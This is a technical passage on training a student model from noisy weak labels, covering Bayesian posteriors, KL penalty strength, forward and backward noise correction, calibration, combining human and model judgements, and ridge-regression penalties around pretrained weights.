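*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression as a threshold for image classifiers. The threshold is the margin by which the classifier must favor another class over the label before the posterior does too.

A label is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because a supervisor that errs is less likely to pick that particular one. At a noise rate of 0.2, L rises from 1.39 with two answers to 2.48 with four and 3.58 with ten. The β for Objective A, still 1/L, falls from 0.72 to 0.40 and 0.28. For example, the base model might give A 0.9, B 0.08 and the other two options 0.01 each on a four-option question. If the weak label is B, it multiplies B's odds against A by 12, and B ends slightly ahead, at 0.51 to 0.48. With only two options and the same supervisor,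 the label would multiply those odds by only 4, and A would stay well ahead.

Labels can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. With ten answers and a noise rate of 0.8, the correct answer receives the label 20% of the time and each wrong answer about 9% of the time, so L is positive, at 0.81. Zhang and colleagues' condition on the noise rate implies that a label carries information until ε reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 here.

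For Objectives B and C, no single β gives the right decision in every case once there are more than two answers. Under Objective C, the student chooses the labelled answer unless the base model's probability for another answer is more than 1/β higher. Bayes' rule depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. In the four-option case, it gives a tie when the other answer is 12 times as probable as the labelled one, for example at 0.60 against 0.05 or 0.90 against 0.075. The differences are 0.55 and 0.825, which require β values of 1.82 and 1.21 respectively. Objective B has a similar problem because the size of its shift depends on the total probability of the remaining answers.

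The even spread of errors is a strong assumption. A supervisor that gets a chemistry question wrong probably picks the plausible wrong option far more often than the absurd one. If all its errors on questions where A is correct go to B, the label B has probability 0.2 when A is correct, and the shift between those two answers is back to 1.39. The formula with K − 1 would then make the student update too strongly on the labels most likely to be wrong.

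### Unequal error rates

Error rates often depend on the correct answer. This is called class-dependent or class-conditional noise, and it means one label can be stronger evidence than the other. Suppose the supervisor is asked whether a program contains a bug, and it answers yes for 90% of the programs that do and 30% of the programs that don't. A yes multiplies the odds of a bug by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a no multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. In log-odds, the shifts are +1.10 and −1.95.

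Objective A needs a β of 0.91 for questions labelled yes and 0.51 for questions labelled no, so no single β is correct for both. If half of the programs contain bugs, the supervisor's overall noise rate is 0.2, and a developer who knew only that rate would set β to 0.72 for all questions. The student would then update too much on a yes label and too little on a no label. For example, if the base model gave a program a 0.22 chance of containing a bug, a yes label should raise that chance to 0.46. With β at 0.72, it rises to 0.53, so the student answers yes when it should answer no.

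The developer has two simple fixes. The first is to let β depend on the label, using the pair of values above. For Objectives B and C, the developer replaces ε in the earlier formulas with the base model's probability for the label at which a Bayesian student switches, which is 0.25 for a yes and 0.125 for a no. This gives β values of 1.82 for a yes and 1.03 for a no under Objective B, and 2.00 and 1.33 under Objective C. The second fix is to return to the log-probability reward in Objective A, where the reward for each answer already includes the right error rate and β stays at 1.

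A noise matrix, T, contains the information for this reward, with a row for each correct answer and a column for each label. In the example, the row for programs with bugs is (0.9, 0.1) and the row for programs without bugs is (0.3, 0.7). Given a label, the Bayesian student needs only that label's column.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this extra detail helps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted 40% of the labels in a pattern that confuses some classes more than others, and gave the training method the true matrix. Their method also pushes the network toward a candidate class on images where the posterior disagrees with the label. The most probable class under the posterior differed from the network's own top prediction on about 3,180 training images. The posterior's class was correct on 74.6% of these and the network's on 60.8%. With everything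 else unchanged, pushing toward the posterior's class instead of the network's raised test accuracy by a modest 1.33 percentage points.

A student that learned to predict the supervisor's labels would still rank programs correctly under class-dependent noise. If the true chance of a bug is p, the chance that the supervisor's label is yes is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p, which rises steadily with p. The student's error would be in its decision threshold, since a true chance of one half corresponds to a predicted label probability of 0.6. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the general point that finding the right threshold is the only difficulty under this kind of noise. This assumes unlimited data and a student that predicts the labels perfectly, which are strong assumptions for fine-tuning.

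### Noise that varies from question to question

A supervisor is also likely to err more on hard questions than on easy ones of the same class. In item-dependent noise, each question x has its own error rate ε(x), its own shift L(x) and therefore its own β. Suppose a supervisor errs on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, with equally many of each, so that the average error rate is again 0.2. In Objective A, β should then be 0.34 for the easy questions and 1.62 for the hard ones.

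With the average rate, the student follows a label whenever the base model gave that answer a probability above 0.2. It therefore wrongly rejects a label with a base probability of 0.1 on an easy question and wrongly accepts one with a base probability of 0.3 on a hard question. If the developer cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, 0.2 is the correct rate, provided that difficulty is unrelated to the base model's errors. But hard questions tend to be hard for both models, which brings back the problem of overlapping mistakes.

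Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, describe a plausible case in which a labeller makes few errors on clear examples of a class and many on borderline ones. The noise is then a curved function of the true class probabilities, and no fixed matrix describes it. A separate matrix for each question, T(x), would cover this case in principle, but someone has to supply the matrices, and estimating them is much harder than estimating one average rate. (Errors that follow a pattern the student can learn cause a further difficulty, which remains even when ε(x) is known.)

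Soft labels partly solve this problem. A soft label is the supervisor's probability distribution over answers, such as 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, where a hard label would be only B. If the supervisor is calibrated and started from even odds, its probability for an answer can serve as the label's reliability on that question. The correct posterior is then proportional to p0(y)s(y), where s(y) is the supervisor's probability for answer y. Objective A produces this posterior with the reward ln s(y) and β = 1. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.9, this soft label lowers it to 0.79, while a 50/50 label leaves it at 0.9.

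Using soft labels directly as cross-entropy targets has a different effect. A 50/50 label means the supervisor doesn't know the answer, so it should count as no evidence, but cross-entropy pulls the student toward 50/50. With the β values for a noise rate of 0.2, Objective C lowers A from 0.9 to 0.75 and Objective B lowers it to about 0.76.

Developers can also make soft labels themselves by taking a weighted average of the noisy label and a model's prediction. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls training on these averages "label refurbishment". *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) does this with predictions from a model that already accounts for the noise matrix. If the prediction comes from the frozen base model, the average is the same as Objective C's target and has the same problems with surprising labels.

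A better target is the posterior q*, which the developer can compute for each labelled question from the base model's probabilities and the noise matrix. The developer then trains on q* with ordinary cross-entropy and no KL penalty. The loss −Σ q*(y) ln q(y) is smallest when q = q*, so there is no β to set. This is practical when each question has a short list of possible answers, but not when the answer is a long text.

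### Training through a noise matrix

Research on noisy labels mostly did not use a pretrained prior. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied two-answer questions whose labels flip at a rate that depends on the correct answer. They showed how to alter any loss so that, averaged over the noise, it equals the loss on the clean labels. With a noise rate of 0.2, the altered loss is 4/3 of the loss on the given label minus 1/3 of the loss on the other answer. When A is correct, the label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the terms for B cancel in the average and leave the loss on A. They also proposed a method that weights the loss by class. On synthetic data, they reported over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

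*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends this to neural networks and any number of classes. Its "backward correction" multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T, which for two classes and symmetric noise gives the weights just described. These weights grow with the noise. At a noise rate of 0.4 they are 3 and −2, so a single label can have a very large effect, and the negative weight leaves the loss with no lower bound. The corrected loss is right on average but can still be inaccurate in one finite training run. In a simulation with flip rates of 0.4 and 0.3 in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), a tuned correction beats the unbiased one.

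Patrini and colleagues' other method, forward correction, leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. The student gives its probabilities for the correct answer, the matrix converts them into probabilities for the label, and the loss compares these with the label that the supervisor gave:

loss = −ln Σ q(y) T(y, ỹ)

Suppose that A is correct for 90% of many similar questions, and the noise rate is 0.2. The labels will be A on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. A student trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns to output 0.74, but one trained through the matrix does best by outputting 0.9, which the matrix turns into 0.74 to match the labels. After training, the developer removes the matrix and uses the student's own probabilities. Patrini and colleagues proved that the model that minimizes this loss over the whole distribution of noisy data also minimizes the original loss on clean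 data. In their experiments, this method did better than the backward method.

In forward correction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) is the student's probabilities minus a posterior. This posterior is the result of applying Bayes' rule to the label, with the student's current probabilities as the prior. Each training step therefore moves the student toward that posterior.

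However, the prior in this calculation moves during training. On the disputed question, the student starts with probability 0.9 on answer A, and the label B gives a target of 0.69. Once the student reaches 0.69, the same label gives a new target of 0.36, then 0.12, then 0.03. Training repeatedly on one label counts it as new evidence each time. Objective A avoids this because the prior in its penalty is the frozen base model, and the label is counted only once.

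### Where forward correction still overfits

In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor estimates of the noise matrix explain the disappointing results of forward correction, as researchers had believed for years. They gave the method the exact matrix. Accuracy on clean test images rose early in training, then fell, and after long enough training matched that of a network trained without correction.

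Their explanation agrees with the moving prior. If each training question has one label and the network is large enough to memorise them all, the loss is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the answer most likely to have produced that label. Under symmetric noise, that answer is the label itself. The guarantee that Patrini and colleagues proved doesn't cover this case, because it assumes unlimited data, in which similar questions come with different labels and the student has to reconcile them instead of memorising each one.

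In Toner and Storkey's example, with two answers and 40% noise, a student that knows every correct answer but has not seen the labels would have an average forward-corrected loss of 0.673. A student that has memorised the labels predicts each one with probability 0.6, for a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.511. Minimising the loss will therefore move a student past knowing the correct answers and toward memorising the labels. Plain cross-entropy is worse, since its minimum is zero.

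They proposed keeping the training loss above a limit computed from the noise rate, by reversing the direction of training whenever the loss falls below it. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. With two other losses, they also computed the limit from deliberately wrong noise rates and found that accuracy peaked near the true rate. This gives some support to choosing a training setting from a noise rate, but the setting was a loss limit rather than a KL penalty, and the image classifiers did not start from a language model's prior. The method also assumes uniform noise. When the noise depended on the class or the image, the limit made plain cross-entropy less accurate.

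Early stopping gives some of the same protection. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, Zhang and colleagues used forward correction with the true matrix and obtained 68.4% accuracy after full training and 72.0% with early stopping. At 50% noise the difference was smaller, 89.1% against 90.0%. Their own method, which needs no early stopping, reached 75.4% at 80% noise and 91.6% at 50%.

Feng and colleagues got a much larger improvement by limiting what the network could change. They froze an image encoder pretrained without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top, using forward correction and Mixup (training on blends of two examples and their labels). At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, this reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary forward correction. But on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, it scored 61.9%, below the 69.8% of ordinary forward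 correction. A version that also trained the encoder scored 72.2%. Staying close to a pretrained model seems to help a lot when that model already represents the task well, and to reduce accuracy when it doesn't.

Forward correction also became steadily more accurate as Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from one to ten. It was much better calibrated than a method that trained on all the correctly labelled examples.

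A penalty can also act on the network's parameters instead of its answers. In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) added the squared distance between the network's parameters and their starting values to the loss. For very wide networks choosing between two answers, they proved an upper bound on the error rate on clean data. One term of the bound grows with the penalty strength. Another shrinks with it but contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), so noisier labels call for a stronger penalty. Because the starting values were random, this penalty prevents memorising without adding any knowledge of the task.

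A developer could combine forward correction with the penalty from Objective B, β KL(q‖p0), which keeps a fixed prior in the loss. For two answers and symmetric noise, the student switches answers at the right point when β = 2(1 − 2ε)/L. This β is 0.73, 0.87 and 0.99 at noise rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The range is far narrower than for the other objectives because the matrix already discounts the label. The student's confidence is closer to the posterior than with Objectives B and C, though still not exact. On the disputed question, this student would give the label a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.39 under Objective B, 0.44 under Objective C and 0.31 in the posterior.

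## Checking whether the combination can beat both sources

With the penalty set correctly, the student's probabilities on each labelled question match the posterior. This doesn't guarantee that the student is right more often than its supervisor or the base model. On the disputed question, the student's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.69, but it still answers A, which was also the base model's answer. If the labels changed only the student's confidence and none of its answers, it would be right exactly as often as the base model.

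The percentages below follow from stated assumptions, except where a named study measured them.

### The condition for a gain

We consider questions with two possible answers, where the base model gives its preferred answer probability c, so c is at least 0.5. We assume that the base model is calibrated, that the supervisor has the same error rate ε < 0.5 whichever answer is correct, and that the supervisor's label and the base model's prediction are independent given the correct answer.

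If the label agrees with the base model, the posterior favours the answer they share. The probability that they agree and are right is c(1 − ε). If they disagree, the posterior favours whichever side is more likely to be right. The base model is right and the label wrong with probability cε, and the reverse happens with probability (1 − c)(1 − ε). The student's accuracy on questions with confidence c is therefore

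c(1 − ε) + max[cε, (1 − c)(1 − ε)]

Adding c(1 − ε) to cε gives c, and adding it to (1 − c)(1 − ε) gives 1 − ε. The whole expression simplifies to

max(c, 1 − ε)

Over a set of questions, the student's accuracy is the average of max(c, 1 − ε), the base model's is the average of c, and the supervisor's is 1 − ε. To beat both, the student needs some questions where c is below 1 − ε, on which it improves on the base model, and others where c is above 1 − ε, on which it improves on the supervisor.

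With two possible answers, the student can do no more than pick the more reliable source for each question. With more than two, the posterior can favour an answer that neither source chose. Suppose the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the label is C. The supervisor gives the label C to 5% of questions whose answer is A, 30% of those whose answer is B and 60% of those whose answer is C. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0225, 0.12 and 0.09, so the posterior favours B.

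### An example with easy and hard questions

Suppose the base model has a confidence of 0.95 on 500 easy questions and 0.60 on 500 hard ones, and the supervisor's labels are 80% accurate on both. The base model alone gets 475 easy questions and 300 hard ones right, or 77.5% overall. The Bayesian student keeps the base model's answers on the easy questions and adopts the labels on the hard ones. It gets 475 easy questions and 400 hard ones right, or 87.5% overall.

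The gain comes entirely from disagreements. On the easy half, the student's answer differs from the label in 115 cases, and the student is right in 95 of them and wrong in 20. On the hard half, the label replaces the base model's answer in 220 cases, correctly in 160 and incorrectly in 60.

The student beats both sources in the example only because the base model's confidence varies across questions. A base model that assigned its preferred answer a probability of 0.775 on every question, and was right 77.5% of the time, would be calibrated and just as accurate as the one in the example. But 0.775 is below the labels' accuracy of 0.8, so the student would adopt every label and score 80%.

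Even then, the labels and the base model together would give better probabilities than either alone. A standard measure is log loss, the average cross-entropy on the correct answer. Any informative label lowers the expected log loss wherever a calibrated base model is uncertain, because the reduction equals the information the label adds about the answer. If the base model's confidence is 0.775 on every question, the log loss falls from 0.53 to 0.40. The student still repeats the supervisor's answers, but its confidence is 0.93 in the two thirds that match the base model's answers and 0.54 in the other third, which a developer could send to an expert.

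The next table shows the penalty's effect in the example with easy and hard questions. It uses Objective A with a reward of 1 for matching the label. With that reward, the noise model implies β = 0.72.

| Penalty strength β | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 87.5% | 0.38 |
| 0.72 | 87.5% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 77.5% | 0.40 |

If the penalty is too strong, the student only matches the base model's accuracy of 77.5%, and if it is too weak, the student only matches the supervisor's 80%. Any β from 0.34 to 2.47 gives the full 87.5%. These limits correspond to assumed noise rates of 5% and 40%, so a developer who had badly misjudged the noise would still get the same answers. The ranges for objectives B and C are also wide, at 0.68 to 4.93 and 1.11 to 5.00. Log loss is more sensitive to β, especially when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.2 it is worse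 than the base model's 0.44, even though accuracy is higher, because the student assigns probability close to 1 to many wrong labels.

The range is so wide partly because the example has only two levels of confidence. If confidence were instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the base model would be 75% accurate, the labels 80% and the posterior 84%. A developer who assumed a noise rate of 0.1 or 0.3 instead of the true 0.2 would get 83%. A small error in the noise rate reduces accuracy very little because it changes the answers only to questions where the two sources are about equally reliable.

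### When the base model is overconfident

Now suppose the base model still assigns 0.95 probability to its answers on the easy half but is right on only 70% of it. The student's answers there still match the base model's, so it scores 70% on the easy half and 80% on the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 75%, 5 points worse than the labels alone.

Recalibration removes this loss. A developer with some clean labels can measure how often the base model is right at each level of confidence and replace 0.95 with 0.70. Both levels are then below 0.8, so the student adopts every label and scores 80%. Recalibration can't restore the gain from combining the two sources, because the base model is no longer the better source on any question.

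Overconfidence doesn't always change the student's answers. If the base model is really 85% accurate on the questions where its confidence is 0.95, it is still the better source on them, and the student scores 82.5%, above both sources. Miscalibration lowers the student's accuracy when the base model's confidence and true accuracy fall on opposite sides of 1 − ε. Underconfidence can therefore hurt too. If the base model is right on 95% of the easy half but its confidence there is only 0.75, the student follows the labels on those questions and scores 80% instead of 87.5%.

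Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, observed both effects in experiments on images. They computed the same kind of posterior, with an image classifier in place of the base model, a human in place of the supervisor, and a noise matrix for the human's mistakes. They also proved a related lower bound on the combination's accuracy for any number of possible answers. The bound is the probability that the classifier's odds for the correct answer, multiplied by the odds implied by the human's label, are at least 1. It is exact when there are two possible answers.

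They then made the classifier more or less confident without changing any of its answers. As it became overconfident, the combination's error rate approached the classifier's, and as it became underconfident, the error rate approached the human's. With calibrated probabilities, the combination beat both:

| Images | Classifier's error rate | Human's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
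| CIFAR-10H (10 classes) | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H (16 classes, distorted images) | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

Ten images with known answers were enough to fit a combination that beat both sources. When Kerrigan and colleagues kept only the classifier's preferred answers and discarded its probabilities, the method did not produce an effective combination on CIFAR-10H. This fits the condition above, since a classifier without probabilities has the same reliability on every image it assigns to a given class. But their evidence covers only image classification, and they report that the human's and the classifier's errors depended only weakly on each other in both sets of images.

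An experiment in which people made the final decision also suggests that informative confidence matters. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people received advice from AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measures this separation by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. An increase of 0.1 in AUC was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better of the person and the AI.

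Recalibration can improve the average match between confidence and accuracy without improving this separation. Suppose half of the easy questions are chemistry, which the base model gets right 70% of the time, and half are history, which it gets right 98% of the time. It reports a confidence of 0.95 on all of them. Recalibrating on the two subjects together replaces 0.95 with 0.84, so the student keeps the base model's answers in both and scores 84% on the easy half. Recalibrating each subject separately gives 0.70 for chemistry and 0.98 for history. The student then adopts the labels in chemistry, keeps the base model's answers in history, and scores 89%.

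### When the labels fail on the same questions

In this example, the base model is again calibrated, and the labels come from the earlier supervisor that errs on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, so they are still 80% accurate on average. A student that assumes a noise rate of 0.2 everywhere scores 95% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, or 80% overall. It no longer improves on the labels, although neither the base model nor the supervisor has become less accurate.

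If the noise rate varies by question, the formula becomes the average of max(c, 1 − ε(x)). The table compares the two approaches for supervisors with the same average accuracy.

| Label accuracy on easy questions | Label accuracy on hard questions | Student assuming ε = 0.2 | Student using the rate for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
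| 95% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 98% | 62% | 78.5% | 80% |

The most useful supervisor is strong where the base model is weak. In the last row, using a single noise rate makes the student worse than the labels, because the student rejects labels on the easy half that are better than the base model's answers. Using the correct rates instead of a single one fixes this.

In the row with 95% and 65%, the correct rates leave accuracy unchanged, since the labels are at least as good as the base model on every question, but they improve the student's confidence estimates. On the hard half, log loss falls from 0.69 with the single rate, which is slightly worse than the base model's 0.67 without any labels, to 0.63 with the correct rates. Overall log loss falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

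Errors can also overlap among questions with the same confidence. In the earlier example of overlapping mistakes, the base model was 90% confident on every question, and the supervisor erred more often where the base model was wrong. This overlap doesn't change the best achievable accuracy when each question has two possible answers and one label. At a given level of confidence, the student's only choice is which source to follow when they disagree. Always following one source gives the student that source's accuracy at that level, so the best it can do is the higher of the two accuracies, however the errors overlap. The accuracy result therefore doesn't require conditional independence. We only need to know how accurate the labels are at each level of the base model's confidence. The student's probabilities, and so its log loss, still depend on the overlap.

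Combinations that look promising often fail. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI judgements on 3,957 questions about tasks such as detecting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. An oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either source gave it would have scored 78.0%.

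No real method could close all of that 12.7-point gap. If two people guess independently on yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time. An oracle choosing between them would score 75%, but nobody could combine their guesses to do better than chance. In the example with easy and hard questions, the posterior would score 87.5%, the best anyone can do with the base model's confidence and the label, while the oracle would score 95.5%.

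Shi and colleagues got much worse results than that. They tested several rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, including one that takes the answer with the higher calibrated confidence, which is close to what the Bayesian student does with two answers. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the chosen answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

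Sonnet's stated confidence was almost as informative as the base model's in the worked example, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.75. The example's labels are right on 80% of the questions that the base model gets wrong, whereas the human committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong and about 76% of those it got right. Rescaling the confidences reduced the calibration error over all the datasets together, but within individual datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Shared errors and uneven calibration are the two problems in the worked example, and here they occurred together. The study doesn't show how much each contributed, and not all of its questions had two answers.

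### Classical results on combining judges

Economists and statisticians studied the combination of fallible judgements long before language models existed. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group that must choose between two equally likely alternatives. The members vote independently, and member i is right with probability pᵢ. The rule most likely to give the correct choice is a weighted vote in which each member has the weight

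ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

These weights are the same log-odds that Bayes' rule adds up. A member who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The stronger member therefore outweighs five of the weaker ones combined, but not six.

When two judges have fixed weights, their vote always follows the one with the larger weight, so it is no more accurate than the better judge. This limit doesn't apply to combining the base model with the label, because the base model's weight changes from question to question. In the example, its weight is 2.94 on easy questions and 0.41 on hard ones, while the label's weight is always 1.39.

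Adding a second label per question can also get past the limit. If the base model has a confidence of 0.775 on every question, a student trained with one 80%-accurate label per question is itself 80% accurate. With two such labels that err independently, no single source outweighs the other two, so the student follows the majority, which is right 88.8% of the time.

The second label has to be independent to have this effect. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984), the sequel by Nitzan and Paroush, covers groups in which some members let others influence their votes. It proves that such a group can never do better than one whose members have the same individual abilities, vote independently and use the best rule. The independent group could collect its members' independent opinions and apply the same influence within its voting rule, so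 it can reproduce anything the other group does. If some members only copy others, the best rule gives them a weight of zero. A second supervisor that repeats the first one's labels would leave the student at 80%.

This suggests collecting a person's label before showing them a model's answer. When Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees' accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy on all questions fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a developer who tracked only the overall noise rate would have missed how much less useful the labels had become. The comparison is observational, so the difference may have other explanations.

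Most sources are neither independent nor copies of each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates whose errors are correlated. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be remarkably low. A simple case shows why. If n estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

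n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.6, two estimates are worth 1.25 independent ones, ten are worth 1.56, and no number of them is worth more than 1.67. For comparison, Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between those of humans and models. Their figures describe right and wrong answers rather than numerical estimates, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but a human label probably adds more to a model's judgement than a second model's label does.

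These results assume that someone knows how good each source is and how much their errors overlap. With that knowledge, an extra source can't do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves this for a person who uses an AI's advice optimally, and attributes any failure to benefit to a mistake in how the person combines the advice with their own judgment.

Without that knowledge, the guarantee becomes weaker. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analysed a forecaster who knows the quality of their own estimate but is unsure of the quality of an AI's. If the forecaster knew exactly how the two estimates relate to the truth, any information in the AI's estimate that their own lacked would help. Now suppose that they know only that the covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth is at least δ, and that the covariance between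 the two errors is at most γ. In the paper's main model, where errors are normally distributed, a fixed rule that uses the AI's estimate is then guaranteed to help if and only if

γ < δv

where v is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own estimate that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less and the condition always holds. If they are positively correlated, the forecaster needs a better AI, or has to be a worse forecaster. On real forecasting and social science questions, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently eliminate it.

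The example with easy and hard questions leaves more room for uncertainty about the labels' accuracy. If the labels are equally accurate on both halves, a student that adopts them only on the hard half beats both sources whenever that accuracy is between 60% and 95%. The range is this wide because the base model is much more confident on the easy half than on the hard half, and because the labels are assumed to be no worse on hard questions.

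### Questions that arrive without a label

All of these accuracies apply to questions that have a weak label. Users of a deployed student ask new questions that no supervisor has labelled, and for these, applying Bayes' rule to each question separately leaves the base model's belief unchanged. A student that learned only the posterior for each training question would score 87.5% on those questions and 77.5% on new ones. The 87.5% is therefore the accuracy of the student's training targets, and it doesn't predict how well the student will perform in use.

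Researchers test students on new questions for this reason. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) set aside 4,000 examples for testing. They also proved that the student's and supervisor's errors, measured by KL divergence from the truth, differ by at most a constant times the square root of the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions. A student that closely imitates its supervisor on new questions therefore can't be much more accurate than the supervisor by this measure. A similar bound applies to calibration, so a close imitator also inherits its supervisor's miscalibration.

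To beat its supervisor in use, the student has to answer some questions that neither has seen differently than the supervisor would, and be right in most of those cases. In the example, the student's answer differed from the label on 115 of 1,000 questions, but it had been given the label for each one. Whether it does something similar on new questions depends on how training on one question changes its answers to others.

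## Setting the penalty when all labels train the same parameters

A student's answers to all questions come from the same parameters, so training on one label also changes its answers to questions that have no label. Suppose ten yes-or-no chess questions use an unfamiliar notation, which might number the rows from the top of the board or from the bottom. The student will answer all ten questions correctly if it adopts the right reading and all ten incorrectly otherwise. Nine of the questions have labels, each wrong with probability 0.2 independently of the others. If the student adopts the reading that most of the labels support, it has a 98% chance of answering every question correctly, including the one without a label and any with a wrong label, while the supervisor has an 80% chance of answering any single question correctly.

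A student can learn even from a supervisor that does no better than chance on some kinds of question. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies images that contain an easy signal (such as a dog's face), a hard signal (such as its tail) or both. The weak model can use only the easy signal, so it guesses when an image contains only the hard one. Suppose 40 images have only the easy signal, 40 have both and 20 have only the hard one. The supervisor labels the first 80 correctly and gets about half of the last 20 right. About 50 of the 60 images with the hard signal therefore have correct labels, which is enough for a stronger student to learn what the hard signal means.

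Oh and colleagues proved that, given enough data and enough images with both signals, the student's error on new images can fall almost to zero while the student still disagrees with many of its training labels. When they kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rose back to about the supervisor's. Their student started from random parameters, so its gain did not come from a pretrained prior.

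With shared parameters, many labels provide evidence about the same quantity. The right penalty therefore depends on the label noise, the number of labels, and how the pretrained model's errors are related across questions.

### A Gaussian prior around the pretrained weights

The calculation is simplest when the answers are numbers and the model is linear. A list of numbers x describes each question, and the model's answer is x·θ, the sum of those numbers weighted by θ. Assume that each true weight differs from its pretrained value in θ0 by an independent Gaussian error with variance τ², and that each label differs from the correct answer by an independent Gaussian error with variance σ².

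A Gaussian error e with variance v has a probability density proportional to exp(−e²/2v). Bayes' rule multiplies the densities for the labels and the prior, so their negative logarithms add. Apart from a constant, the negative log of the posterior is

Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² / 2σ² + ‖θ − θ0‖² / 2τ²

where ‖θ − θ0‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't move the minimum, and gives

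Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² + λ‖θ − θ0‖², with λ = σ²/τ²

The most probable weights minimise the squared error on the labels plus λ times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Here λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise and τ² is the prior variance of each weight around its pretrained value. The penalty should therefore be stronger when the labels are noisier and weaker when the pretrained weights are less reliable. If σ² is 4 and τ² is 0.25, λ is 16. For a single weight that every question measures directly (x = 1), the pretrained value counts for as much as 16 labels.

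Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, use this objective as a model of fine-tuning and give its solution:

θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ (Xᵀỹ + λθ0)

Here X has one row for each training question. Setting θ0 to zero gives ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks all weights toward zero. *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* (2021) shows that a penalty centred on another task's weights can beat the best-tuned ridge regression if the other task is related closely enough and its weights are accurate enough.

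Published formulas for λ can look different because they scale the loss differently. For ridge regression with d weights, each with prior variance τ² = 1/d, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives the best penalty as σ²d/n. This is σ²/τ² divided by n, because the paper averages the squared error over n examples instead of summing it. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) finds the same dependence on the noise, the number of weights and the number of examples.

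### The penalties that beat both sources

Consider a single weight. Let V be the expected squared error of an estimate based on the labels alone, and let R be the pretrained weight's expected squared error divided by V. The student puts weight w on the label-based estimate and 1 − w on the pretrained value. If the errors of the two sources are independent and the labels' errors average to zero, the student's expected squared error is

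V [w² + R(1 − w)²]

The student beats the labels when the bracket is below 1. Subtracting w² from both sides gives R(1 − w)² < (1 − w)(1 + w), and dividing by 1 − w gives

w > (R − 1)/(R + 1)

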